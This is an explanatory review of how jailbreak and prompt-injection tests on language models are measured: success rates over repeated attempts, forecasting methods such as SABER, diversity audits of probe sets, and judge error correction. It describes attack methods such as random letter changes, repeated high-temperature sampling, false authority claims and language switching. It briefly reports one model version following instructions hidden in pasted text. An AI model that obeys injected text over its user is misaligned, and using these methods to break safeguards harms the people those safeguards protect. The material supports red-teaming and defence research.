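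VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the three figures as results for coding environments. Opus 4.5 did much better in Anthropic's actual coding test, which used Gray Swan's Shade attacker. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting, the ASR was 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. Starting from 0.3%, the formula would predict about 45% for 200 attempts. Later attempts should have been more successful than the formula assumes, because the attacker could use the 200 attempts to refine its attack. A few weak scenarios probably account for most of the successes.

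A safeguard can lower the one-attempt rate and still make no difference to a persistent attacker. Anthropic also ran Shade against agents that operate a computer through its screen. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, added safeguards cut the one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, the safeguards no longer lowered the rate, which was 85.7% without them and 92.9% with them. That increase is probably noise, because it amounts to one scenario if the test had 14, as Anthropic's later tests did.

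When a test allows many attempts, the reported rate may be the success rate per attempt rather than ASR@k. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported an ASR of 1.4% with improved safeguards. That figure is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be far higher.

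Newer models do better, but on a different test. By July 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had retired ART because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. On the replacement, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, attackers targeting Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. The attacks and scenarios differ from ART's, so these rates don't continue the Opus 4.5 curve, and they cover only 15 attempts rather than 100.

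### Asking the same thing fifty times

Repeated attempts can also make an attack method look better than it is. In the comparison described earlier, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 replies to each request for their own method, eight from each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, but only one for the gradient attack GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. GCG produces a new version of its attack at each of 500 steps, so a tester could try 392 of those versions and count a success if any works.

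Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' claim that the sampling settings matter. These settings control how randomly a model chooses words. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes unlikely words more common. Using the same 100 requests and two Llama 2 chat models, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each request under each of the 49 combinations of settings. In the results they plot, the success rate for a single reply was about 20% under nearly all combinations, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature.

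This happens because temperature changes how *p* varies across requests. At low temperature, a model tends to give much the same reply every time, so some requests nearly always succeed and others almost never do. At higher temperature, many of the successful requests succeed less often, but more of the others go from almost no chance to a small one. The average hardly changes, while the rate over 49 replies goes up. In the extreme case, a 20% average could mean that a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 20% however many replies the attacker draws. If every request instead had a 20% chance, nearly all of them would succeed at least once in 49 replies.

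Simply repeating a request can therefore compete with more elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks, and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same requests with a single reply each. The best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% (±4 points), also counting the best of about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60% on this model.

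The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the 160 requests are harmless, so the 83% is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. It still gives reason to doubt how much the jailbreaks add, because Chu and colleagues tested them on the same requests. Anyone who reports a best-of-*k* rate for a new attack should show that it beats sending the plain request *k* times.

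### Forecasting large numbers of attempts

A real attacker with a script can make thousands of attempts, and a tester may not be able to afford that many for every goal. Estimating the rate for fewer attempts than the test made is easy. If *c* of *n* attempts at a goal succeeded, the estimate for that goal is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that include at least one success:

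1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two successes in ten attempts, for example, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The method comes from research on programs written by language models, where a test asks whether any of *k* programs works. It cannot be used when *k* is larger than *n*.

Forecasting beyond *n* requires an assumption about how the curve continues. An early one came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes and others, in 2024. Their attack makes random changes to a request, such as altering letters or capitalisation, and keeps sending new versions until one works. They found that the success rate followed a power law across many models:

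−ln(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b).

*N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks −ln(ASR) by the same factor. For example, if the rate is 20% with ten attempts and 50% with 100, −ln(ASR) falls from 1.61 to 0.69, which is 0.43 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.43 again gives 0.30, or a rate of 74% with 1,000 attempts.

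Hughes and others had found a pattern without a theory of why it held or what determined its slope. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law from the spread of *p* over the goals. Their method, called SABER, makes two assumptions:

- Each goal has its own fixed success probability, and every attempt at it is independent of the others.
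- These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β.

Averaging (1 − p)^N over a beta distribution gives the expected share of goals that survive *N* attempts. When *N* is large, this share is close to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β but not on *N*. When the success rate is close to 100%, this is practically the same as the earlier power law, with α in the place of *b*.

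α describes how many goals have a success probability near zero. If α is small, there are many such goals and the curve flattens early. With an α of 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the surviving share by half, while with an α of 1 they cut it by nine-tenths. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as making the risk grow quickly, which is the reverse of what their formula implies.)

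To make a forecast, the tester makes *n* attempts at each goal and counts the successes, then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that Feng and colleagues recommend starts from the measured rate at *n*, which removes the need to know C:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If an attacker has reached 60% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

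Averaging *p* across goals before applying the formula makes the forecast too high. Applying the formula to each goal and then averaging the results avoids this error. But estimating each goal's *p* as the share of attempts that succeeded makes the forecast too low, because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. A goal with a true *p* of 0.5% has about a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but would almost certainly have at least one in 1,000. SABER avoids this problem by using the results for all the goals to estimate how many of the zeros are likely to be small probabilities.

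### How accurate are the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using every combination of three attackers, two targets and two judges. The first attacker makes random letter changes, as Hughes and others did. The second, ADV-LLM, is a model trained to write text to add to the end of a request. The third, Jailbreak-R1, is a reasoning model trained to rewrite the request. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini.

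Based on 100 attempts per request, SABER's forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the goal-by-goal method. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, HarmBench's own classifier.

| Attacker | Actual rate at 1,000 attempts | Goal-by-goal forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
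| Random letter changes | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The largest error in the 12 combinations was six points, a forecast of 82.5% for an actual rate of 88.6%. SABER's forecast was too low in nine combinations and too high in only two, both times by less than a point. A forecast that is too high is not a lower bound, so using a forecast as one depends on the model being right, while a measured rate counts successes that have already happened.

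The method also works with less data, but less accurately. The average error in predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points when using 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points when using 200. Feng and colleagues can also use the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts, they forecast that Jailbreak-R1 would need about 382 to succeed on 95% of the requests on Llama. It needed 320.

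However, all 12 combinations had an actual rate of at least 72% at 1,000 attempts. These targets are so vulnerable that 100 attempts produce plenty of successes from which to estimate α. A developer who has seen attacks succeed on only a few goals would have much less data for that estimate, and the experiment doesn't show how well SABER works in that case.

A beta distribution also gives every goal some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of goals is unbreakable, and the curve levels off at 1 − π. But π can be hard to estimate from a small test, because a goal with a *p* of 0.1% will usually look unbreakable after 100 attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures have this ambiguity, since the two illustrations separated only beyond the range of the test.

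### A different attacker has a different curve

SABER assumes that attempts are independent, which suits a script that sends random variations but not an attacker that learns. In the memory experiment by Jain and colleagues, only the attacker that could see its earlier attempts won any contests. A forecast based on the other attacker's results would not have predicted those wins, even for the same number of attempts.

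Even among attackers that SABER can model, one attacker's curve doesn't predict another's. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeds more often than random letter changes on the first attempt, but by the fifteenth, the letter changes have succeeded more often. A tester who chose between them by one-attempt rate would therefore pick the one that does worse over many attempts. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted α and β apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, target and judge.

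Suppose this tester had correctly forecast ADV-LLM's 75% success rate at 1,000 attempts. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on nearly all of the same requests, with the same target, judge and number of attempts. If the threat model allows both attackers, the forecast is about 25 points below the target's true vulnerability, and running more attempts with ADV-LLM would be a slow way to discover the gap.

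## How is the variety of a probe set audited, and what does an audit prove?

A tester with 1,000 successful probes may have found hundreds of ways to break a system, or one way that works on many requests. The attack success rate (ASR) can be the same in both cases. An audit of variety measures how much the probes differ, to help tell these cases apart. The distinction is important to developers who want to repair the system or train it to resist attacks. Readers of the ASR can also use the audit to judge how much of the evidence depends on a single weakness.

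An auditor can examine every probe in the test or only the successful ones. The full set shows which techniques the tester tried, and a low success rate is no evidence about untried techniques. The successful probes show which techniques worked, and technique coverage counts those techniques.

### Removing near-duplicates

Audits usually start by removing probes that repeat one another. A program turns each probe into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The auditor picks a threshold, groups the probes that are at least that similar, and keeps one from each group.

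Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, applied this method to part of a dataset of 47,524 attacks on models that read both images and text. They define redundancy as the share of probes that the clean-up would remove:

redundancy = Σ (group size − 1) / N,

where N is the number of probes. If 100 probes contain one group of five, one group of three and 92 probes unlike any other, the clean-up removes 4 + 2 = 6 of them, so the redundancy is 6%.

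In PHANTOM, the redundancy was 11.58% at a threshold of 80% similarity and 8.91% at 90%. Comparing the two thresholds shows how close the repeats are. Among probes generated against Qwen3.5-27B, the rate barely changed, from 12.86% to 12.55%, so almost all the repeats were close copies. Among those generated against DeepSeek-VL2, it fell from 6.45% to 3.18%, so about half the repeats were looser paraphrases.

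Choosing the threshold takes judgement. Gallivanone and colleagues removed only attack goals that were more than 90% similar, because a threshold of 80% often grouped goals with different meanings.

The redundancy rates cover only two of PHANTOM's five attack methods, which together produced about 15,000 of the attacks. In two of the other methods, the harmful request is in the image and the text follows a shared template, so comparing only the text would make the attacks look almost identical. Even for the two methods covered, a low redundancy rate doesn't mean the probes use many techniques. About nine in ten of them remain after the clean-up, but they all come from the same two methods.

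### Differences in wording and meaning

The next step is to measure how much the remaining probes differ. Self-BLEU is a common measure of overlap in wording. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each probe with all the others and averages the scores, so a high score means that the probes repeat each other's phrases. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check of the same kind, counting a successful prompt as new only if its similarity to every earlier one, measured on pairs of adjacent words, is below one third.

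Auditors measure differences in meaning by the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the probes' embeddings. This can detect that two probes make the same point in different words, which Self-BLEU would miss.

An attacker can score well on both measures without using a new technique. The pupil who tricks the homework tutor could pose as a teacher in one message and as an examiner in the next, then begin a third with a paragraph about the weather. These messages share few words and their embeddings may be far apart, but all three rely on a false claim of authority. A tutor that had learned to ignore such claims would resist all three.

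*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses RL-Hammer, an attacking model trained to write prompt injections. Its developers tried rewarding it for low word overlap and large embedding distances. The model learned to get these rewards by changing capitalization and wording or adding irrelevant text at the start, while still using the same strategy.

The goal of an attack can also distort the measurement. Names, email addresses and account numbers can make up much of a short injection, so two injections with different goals look different even if they use the same trick. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) therefore replaces the goal and any names with placeholders before comparing embeddings.

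### Labelling and counting techniques

To count techniques, an auditor needs a list of them and a rule for recognising each one. Damianakis and Psounis use PIAtlas, their own taxonomy of prompt injections, which has 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The six classes concern:

- whether the text comes across as an instruction, and with what priority
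- who appears to have written it
- how readable it is
- what reason it gives for complying
- what situation or role it sets up
- what form of answer it asks for

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection in three separate calls, without being told which attacker had written it. Each label had to come with a quotation from the injection, and a technique counted if at least two of the three calls found it. Labelling the finished text is important because attackers don't always write what they are asked to. When the researchers' own attacker set out to use a particular technique and its injection succeeded, the labels included that technique only 78% of the time.

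The labels also contain errors. In a calibration test on sub-techniques, 89% of the labels from a single call were correct, and they covered 87% of the sub-techniques present. The model provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls, so the main comparison leaves out about 10% of the scenarios that one rival attacker had broken and 5% of those that another had broken. This may slightly lower the coverage reported for those two attackers.

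Once each probe has a label, the auditor can count the techniques, but a plain count treats a technique with 900 successes the same as one with ten. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 successful probes use one technique and that ten other techniques account for ten each. The count is 11, though nearly all the successes come from one technique. The effective number of techniques takes these shares into account. It is the exponential of the entropy:

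effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of successes that use technique *i*. The main technique contributes 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.095 to the entropy, and the ten others together contribute 10 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.461. The total is 0.555, and exp(0.555) is about 1.7. If all 11 techniques were equally common, the effective number would be 11.

The 1.7 measures how concentrated the evidence is, while the 11 is the number of weaknesses the developer needs to fix. Each of the ten rarer techniques has succeeded ten times, and a real attacker needs only one of them.

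The formula assumes one technique per probe, but attackers often combine several. The Vendi score avoids this problem because it needs no labels. It applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the probes' similarity matrix, divided by the number of probes, instead of to the shares. The score ranges from 1, when all the probes are identical, to the number of probes, when they have nothing in common. But it has the same weaknesses as the embeddings used to measure similarity, so an attacker can raise it by adding irrelevant text.

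### Comparing attackers at equal sample sizes

An attacker with more successes usually covers more techniques, just as a longer walk turns up more species of bird. To compare two attackers fairly, the auditor estimates how many techniques each would show in the same number of successes, *k*. If technique *i* accounts for nᵢ of *n* successes, the expected number is

Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, k) / C(n, k)].

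Each term is the chance that a random sample of *k* successes includes technique *i*, computed with the same formula as the earlier estimate of ASR@k. In the example above, a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 successes would contain about 7.5 of the 11 techniques on average.

Damianakis and Psounis built an attacker, AutoPI, to cover the taxonomy's sub-techniques. In the version called AutoPI-Full, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique in each scenario, then rewrites each failed injection up to three times using feedback from a judge. A second version skips the taxonomy and only rewrites AgentDojo's fixed injection.

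PIMiner and Climbing the Hill were both compared with earlier attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner uses a library of strategies that it collected before the test, partly by attacking the same model. Climbing the Hill is an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets.

| Attacker | ASR by scenario, equal computing cost | Techniques found, of 34 | Techniques expected in 98 successes | Vendi score for 98 successes |
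|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed injection | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| AutoPI-Full | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 | 5.9 |

(The rival attackers' coverage comes from longer runs than their success rates, which should favour them on coverage.)

AutoPI-Full found nine more techniques than PIMiner in total, but only 2.5 more at equal sample sizes. The smaller gap may understate AutoPI-Full's lead, because a small sample of successful injections covers more techniques when each one combines more. The rival attackers' injections carry five or six sub-technique labels on average, compared with about two for those from AutoPI's sweep through the taxonomy.

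A more serious concern is that AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that the researchers use to score them. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this with embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. On the Vendi score, AutoPI-Full and PIMiner tied with one embedding model, and PIMiner led with another. AutoPI-Full led with both models on the scenarios that the fixed injection had failed to break. The evidence is therefore strong that AutoPI-Full finds more techniques from the taxonomy, but weaker that its attacks are more varied in general.

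Coverage is much less informative when few attacks succeed. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI-Full broke 6 of 97 scenarios, using techniques from five of the six classes. Recent attackers covered between one and four classes, so its coverage appears in the abstract as 25% to 400% higher than theirs. With four to six successes per attacker, one more success could change the ranking.

### Training can narrow an attacker

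Reinforcement learning makes an attacking model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward counts only successes, the model may settle on a few techniques that work. OpenAI saw this in early versions of GPT-Red. More than 99% of the successful attacks in Climbing the Hill include a claim of authority.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* tracks the narrowing during training. In three separate runs, an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B and a defender based on Phi-4-mini trained against each other for 12 rounds. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares the spread of these attacks with the spread before training:

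ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0).

Here d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between the attacks written for request *b* after *u* updates, and the sums run over the requests. An ADR of 0.63 means the attacks have lost 37% of their original spread.

| Run | ADR after 12 rounds | ADR matched for length | First-attempt ASR by request before training | First-attempt ASR by request after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
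| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

The success rates are against the original defender, so they measure how much the attacker improved. Those rates alone show that three attackers got much better, but not that their attacks were becoming more alike.

Part of the fall in ADR comes from length, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings and the attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs. The third column compares attacks of similar length and shows a smaller loss, though the group of longest attacks still covers a range of lengths. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied at first, with ADR reaching 1.41 and 1.66, so an early audit would have found an increase.

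ADR also doesn't show how many techniques remain. The paper sorts successful attacks into seven families, such as hypothetical framing (presenting the request as fiction or a thought experiment). By the end of run 1, 79% of successes used hypothetical framing. In run 3, 32% did, and three other families each accounted for 17% to 30%. Converting the paper's entropies into an effective number of families gives about two for the last four updates of run 1 and about four throughout run 3, though the two runs had almost the same ADR. The attacks in run 3 may have become more alike in wording or structure without converging on one technique.

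The family labels are rough because a program matched each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions, and no person checked its assignments. The researcher also stopped the runs after seeing the ADR fall below a preset threshold, which may make the decline look slightly more certain than it is. Every run used the same training method, so the experiment doesn't show which part of that method caused the loss.

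### Can more successes make a worse training set?

Developers often train a model on the attacks that succeeded against it. He et al. tested whether training on more of these attacks makes the model more robust. They ran two attacking tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker's task. PISmith produced 7,132 successful injections and succeeded on 69% of the pairs. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded on 33%.

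They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning and attacked both copies with three methods not used in their training. With the most successful of the three methods, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

This result comes from only 40 tasks, so the two rates correspond to 19 and 11 tasks. If the samples were independent, two equally vulnerable models would show a gap this large by chance about one time in fifteen. The researchers repeated the comparison with a different training method and on Llama-3.1-8B. In these three other settings, the gap was only one or two tasks, and in one of them PISmith's collection produced the more robust model. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a more robust model, but weak evidence that PISmith's collection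 is worse.

He and colleagues suggest that PISmith's extra successes mostly repeat the same strategies. They test this with an *explainability score*, which measures how well the strategies in a collection account for an attack from elsewhere. It takes four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. A program converts the explanations into embeddings and looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. The researchers call this set a dictionary.
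3. For a new attack, the program finds the few strategies in the dictionary that best match its explanation.
4. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely those strategies explain the attack, and the program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

Rewording an injection barely changes its score, because the explanation stays much the same. An attack that uses a strategy missing from the dictionary should score close to zero.

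The test attacks came from ChatInject, a published set of injections that imitate the format of a chat. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 even as its collection kept growing. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two stages of training. This supports the explanation that later successes added few new strategies.

The drift also reveals a flaw in the score, because a larger collection contains every strategy in the smaller one, so its actual coverage can't be lower. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies may crowd out rare ones when the program builds the dictionary. A low score could therefore mean that the collection lacks a strategy or that the dictionary leaves it out. The test also uses only one family of unseen attacks, and the same collection might explain another family much better.

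Damianakis and Psounis cite another case in which a narrow set of attacks seems to have made a defence worse. In research on the task-alignment defence described earlier, the generated attacks added to the training data clustered around two templates, and adding them raised the ASR of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Attackers that reward variety

One response is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Beutel and others did this in 2024, using reinforcement learning with an embedding-based measure of attack style. Rainbow Teaming, another early method, looked for a successful attack in every cell of a grid of harm categories and attack styles. A grid is harder to game than an embedding distance because adding irrelevant text doesn't fill a new cell, but the method can only fill cells its designers thought of.

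In Jailbreak-Zero, Hu and colleagues measured the downside of making an attacker more varied. Their attacker generates thousands of prompts for each of 14 safety policies, and the successful ones become training data for its next version. Removing similar examples from that data makes the attacker more varied. The attacker's diversity score is the average number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.

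| Training data for each policy | ASR by prompt | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 196.1 |
| 2,000 examples, similar ones kept | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| The least repetitive 2,000 of 3,000 | 54.9% | 216.1 |
| The least repetitive 2,000 of 5,000 | 52.5% | 346.4 |

Ordinary training more than doubled the success rate and slightly reduced the number of topics. Choosing less repetitive examples then nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points, which seems a small loss. But the number of topics doesn't measure the variety of techniques. An attacker that used the same fictional framing for 300 kinds of crime would score well here, though its effective number of techniques would be 1.

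Variety lowered the success rate much more for AutoPI. With 529 attempts per scenario, the version that only rewrites AgentDojo's fixed injection broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, and AutoPI-Full broke 42.9% with 31. The fixed injection is a strong starting point on AgentDojo, so attempts with other techniques were often less productive. On a second benchmark, where the same injection broke none of the 41 scenarios, AutoPI-Full broke 14 and the rewriting version broke 12. The difference is small, but it suggests that variety lowers the success rate less when the tester has no strong attack to start from.

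Other researchers report no trade-off between variety and success. He and colleagues built an attacker whose reward for each success is larger when its existing dictionary explains the attack poorly. It broke 71% of the 560 training pairs on Qwen3-4B, compared with 69% for PISmith, and 41% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 27%. Models trained on its attacks also did better against the unseen methods in all four settings. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite prompts from the viewpoint of a described person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They report higher success rates than RainbowPlus, an earlier method for generating varied prompts, with no loss of diversity in the prompts.

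Differences in how researchers count successes may explain some of the disagreement. A new technique that works less often than the main one lowers the ASR by attempt, which is close to what Jailbreak-Zero measures. But it can raise the ASR by goal if it reaches goals that the main technique misses, just as combining attackers tightens a lower bound. The attacker in PIPETTE had thousands of attempts to benefit from this, whereas AutoPI-Full gave each sub-technique at most four tries per scenario.

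### Estimating what the audit has missed

Auditors can estimate how much remains to be found with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during and after the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success uses a technique not yet seen is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of techniques that appear exactly once among *n* successes. If many techniques have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

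In the example with 1,000 successes, each of the rarer techniques appears ten times. None appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Suppose instead that the last 100 successes come from nine techniques with ten successes each and ten techniques with one each. The estimate is then 10/1,000, or 1%.

An estimate of zero doesn't prove that no techniques are missing, even if the estimate's assumptions hold. A technique that makes up 0.1% of an attacker's successes has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 of them. The estimate also assumes that the successes are independent, which is doubtful for an attacker that builds on what has already worked.

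A more basic limit is that the estimate describes only what the same attacker would find next with the same goals and method against the same target. An attacker that writes only in English will never succeed by switching languages, so its Good–Turing estimate could be zero even if that technique worked every time. Similarly, in the AutoPI experiment, three rival attackers had up to 788 labelled successes each, but none came from switching languages. AutoPI did succeed this way, in one case by writing the whole injection in French.

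AutoPI-Full missed techniques too. It never succeeded with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeals, though at least one rival succeeded with each of them. Between them, the attackers had a success with all 34 techniques on the list, but none of them managed it alone. An auditor who had only AutoPI-Full's results might have concluded that the target could resist three techniques that in fact worked. (AutoPI-Full stops at its first success in each scenario, so it may not have given every technique a fair chance.)

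Comparing attackers in this way reveals more than any statistic calculated from one attacker's successes, but it can't show that the list of techniques is complete. Damianakis and Psounis expect their taxonomy to grow as researchers describe new techniques. The taxonomy also deliberately leaves out some differences between attacks, including where the attacker places the text. In a case they cite, Anthropic trained early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results, which left those versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. An audit could find all 34 techniques in a probe set that places injections only in tool results.

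### A narrow set can still give a valid bound

A success rate from a narrow probe set is still a valid lower bound, because an attacker who uses only one technique is an allowed attacker. Leaving out other techniques can only make the bound looser than necessary.

A narrow attacker can even give a tighter bound than a broad one, so high coverage doesn't guarantee a tight bound. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which a general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker limited to one technique, disguising the injection as part of the conversation's structure, broke it in 64%. In their own comparison, Climbing the Hill covered ten fewer techniques than AutoPI-Full but broke almost twice as many scenarios.

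An audit is most useful when a developer changes the system and repeats the test. In the worked example, a filter that blocks only the main technique would stop 900 of the 1,000 successful probes. The success rate on those probes would fall from 100% to 10%, but the other ten techniques would work as well as before for any attacker who knew them.

Damianakis and Psounis report a similar pattern in tests of three real defences with ASPIRE, a red-teaming system that counts distinct vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability is a combination of a harmful outcome, an attack method and a setting. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most, but MELON removed the most distinct vulnerabilities (18.8%, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard). None of the three defences reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

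## What can make a reported rate too high?

A reported rate is not a lower bound if it exceeds the true vulnerability. This often happens because judges count failed attacks as successes. A rate can also be too high because the attacker's goals are harmless, because the attacker has more access than the threat model allows, or because the tester chose scenarios in which the system had already failed.

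### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can count a failed attack as a success or miss a real success. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two errors combine when each goal gets one attempt:

expected observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, the share of attacks that really succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

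Suppose the true success rate α is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%. In 10,000 attacks, 100 really succeed. The judge counts 90 of them as successes, along with 297 of the 9,900 failures. The observed rate is 387 in 10,000, or about 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of the recorded successes are false.

These error rates are realistic. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests how well models resist jailbreaks, team members labelled 600 attempts by hand. The automated judge had an FPR of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The table puts those figures into the formula.

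| True rate | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 39.4% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and too low when it is above that point, where FNR is the share of real successes that the judge misses. For this judge, the crossover is at about 9%.

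Tests of the best current models are therefore the most affected by false positives. When nearly every attack fails, the judge has far more chances to count a failure as a success than to miss a real success. If a developer cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the observed rate would fall only from 3.0% to 2.4%, and the developer could easily mistake a tenfold improvement for noise.

A very low observed success rate limits how high the judge's false positive rate (FPR) can be. Anthropic reported a 0.2% success rate for single injection attempts against Claude Opus 5, and a judge that counts 2.3% of failures as successes could not have produced a rate that low. But when a test records only a few successes, all of them could still be false. According to OpenAI, the one old human attack that still seemed to work on GPT-5.6 was a grading error.

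### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (3.87 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 0.01, or 1%. The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR.

The correction also requires replies that both people and the judge have labelled. It uses real successes to estimate the TPR and real failures to estimate the FPR. When the true rate is low, the failures matter most, and many are needed. If the judge counts 3 of 100 labelled failures as successes, the 95% interval for its FPR runs from about 1% to 8.5%. That range includes 3.9%, which would be enough to explain every success in the example. Even with 1,000 labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty puts the corrected rate at 1% plus or minus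 1.2 points, however many attacks the test included.

The labelled sample may contain a larger share of successes than the test does, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. But choosing replies by the judge's verdict changes those rates. The *AI Security Leaderboard* drew 400 of its 600 examples to balance replies that the judge had flagged with replies that it had not. Such a sample has too many false positives among its failed attacks, so the FPR comes out too high unless the researchers weight the labels. Human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that testers who treat them as the truth are measuring how often the judge agrees with the annotators.

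A tester who needs only a lower bound can avoid most of this by having people check every recorded success and discard the false ones. The tester doesn't need to know the TPR, because missed successes can only lower the rate. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), people checked all 65 replies that a judge had flagged for one combination of attack and target, and the attack success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%.

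### How often are judges wrong?

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs many known attacks against a model and reports a success rate for each category. Most of Garak's judges follow simple rules, such as searching for typical refusal phrases. A rule like that can count an unexpectedly worded refusal as a successful attack.

The researchers ran 25 attack categories three times against three models, which produced about 23,000 replies. They scored the same replies with Garak's own judges and with Grok 4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the worst category.

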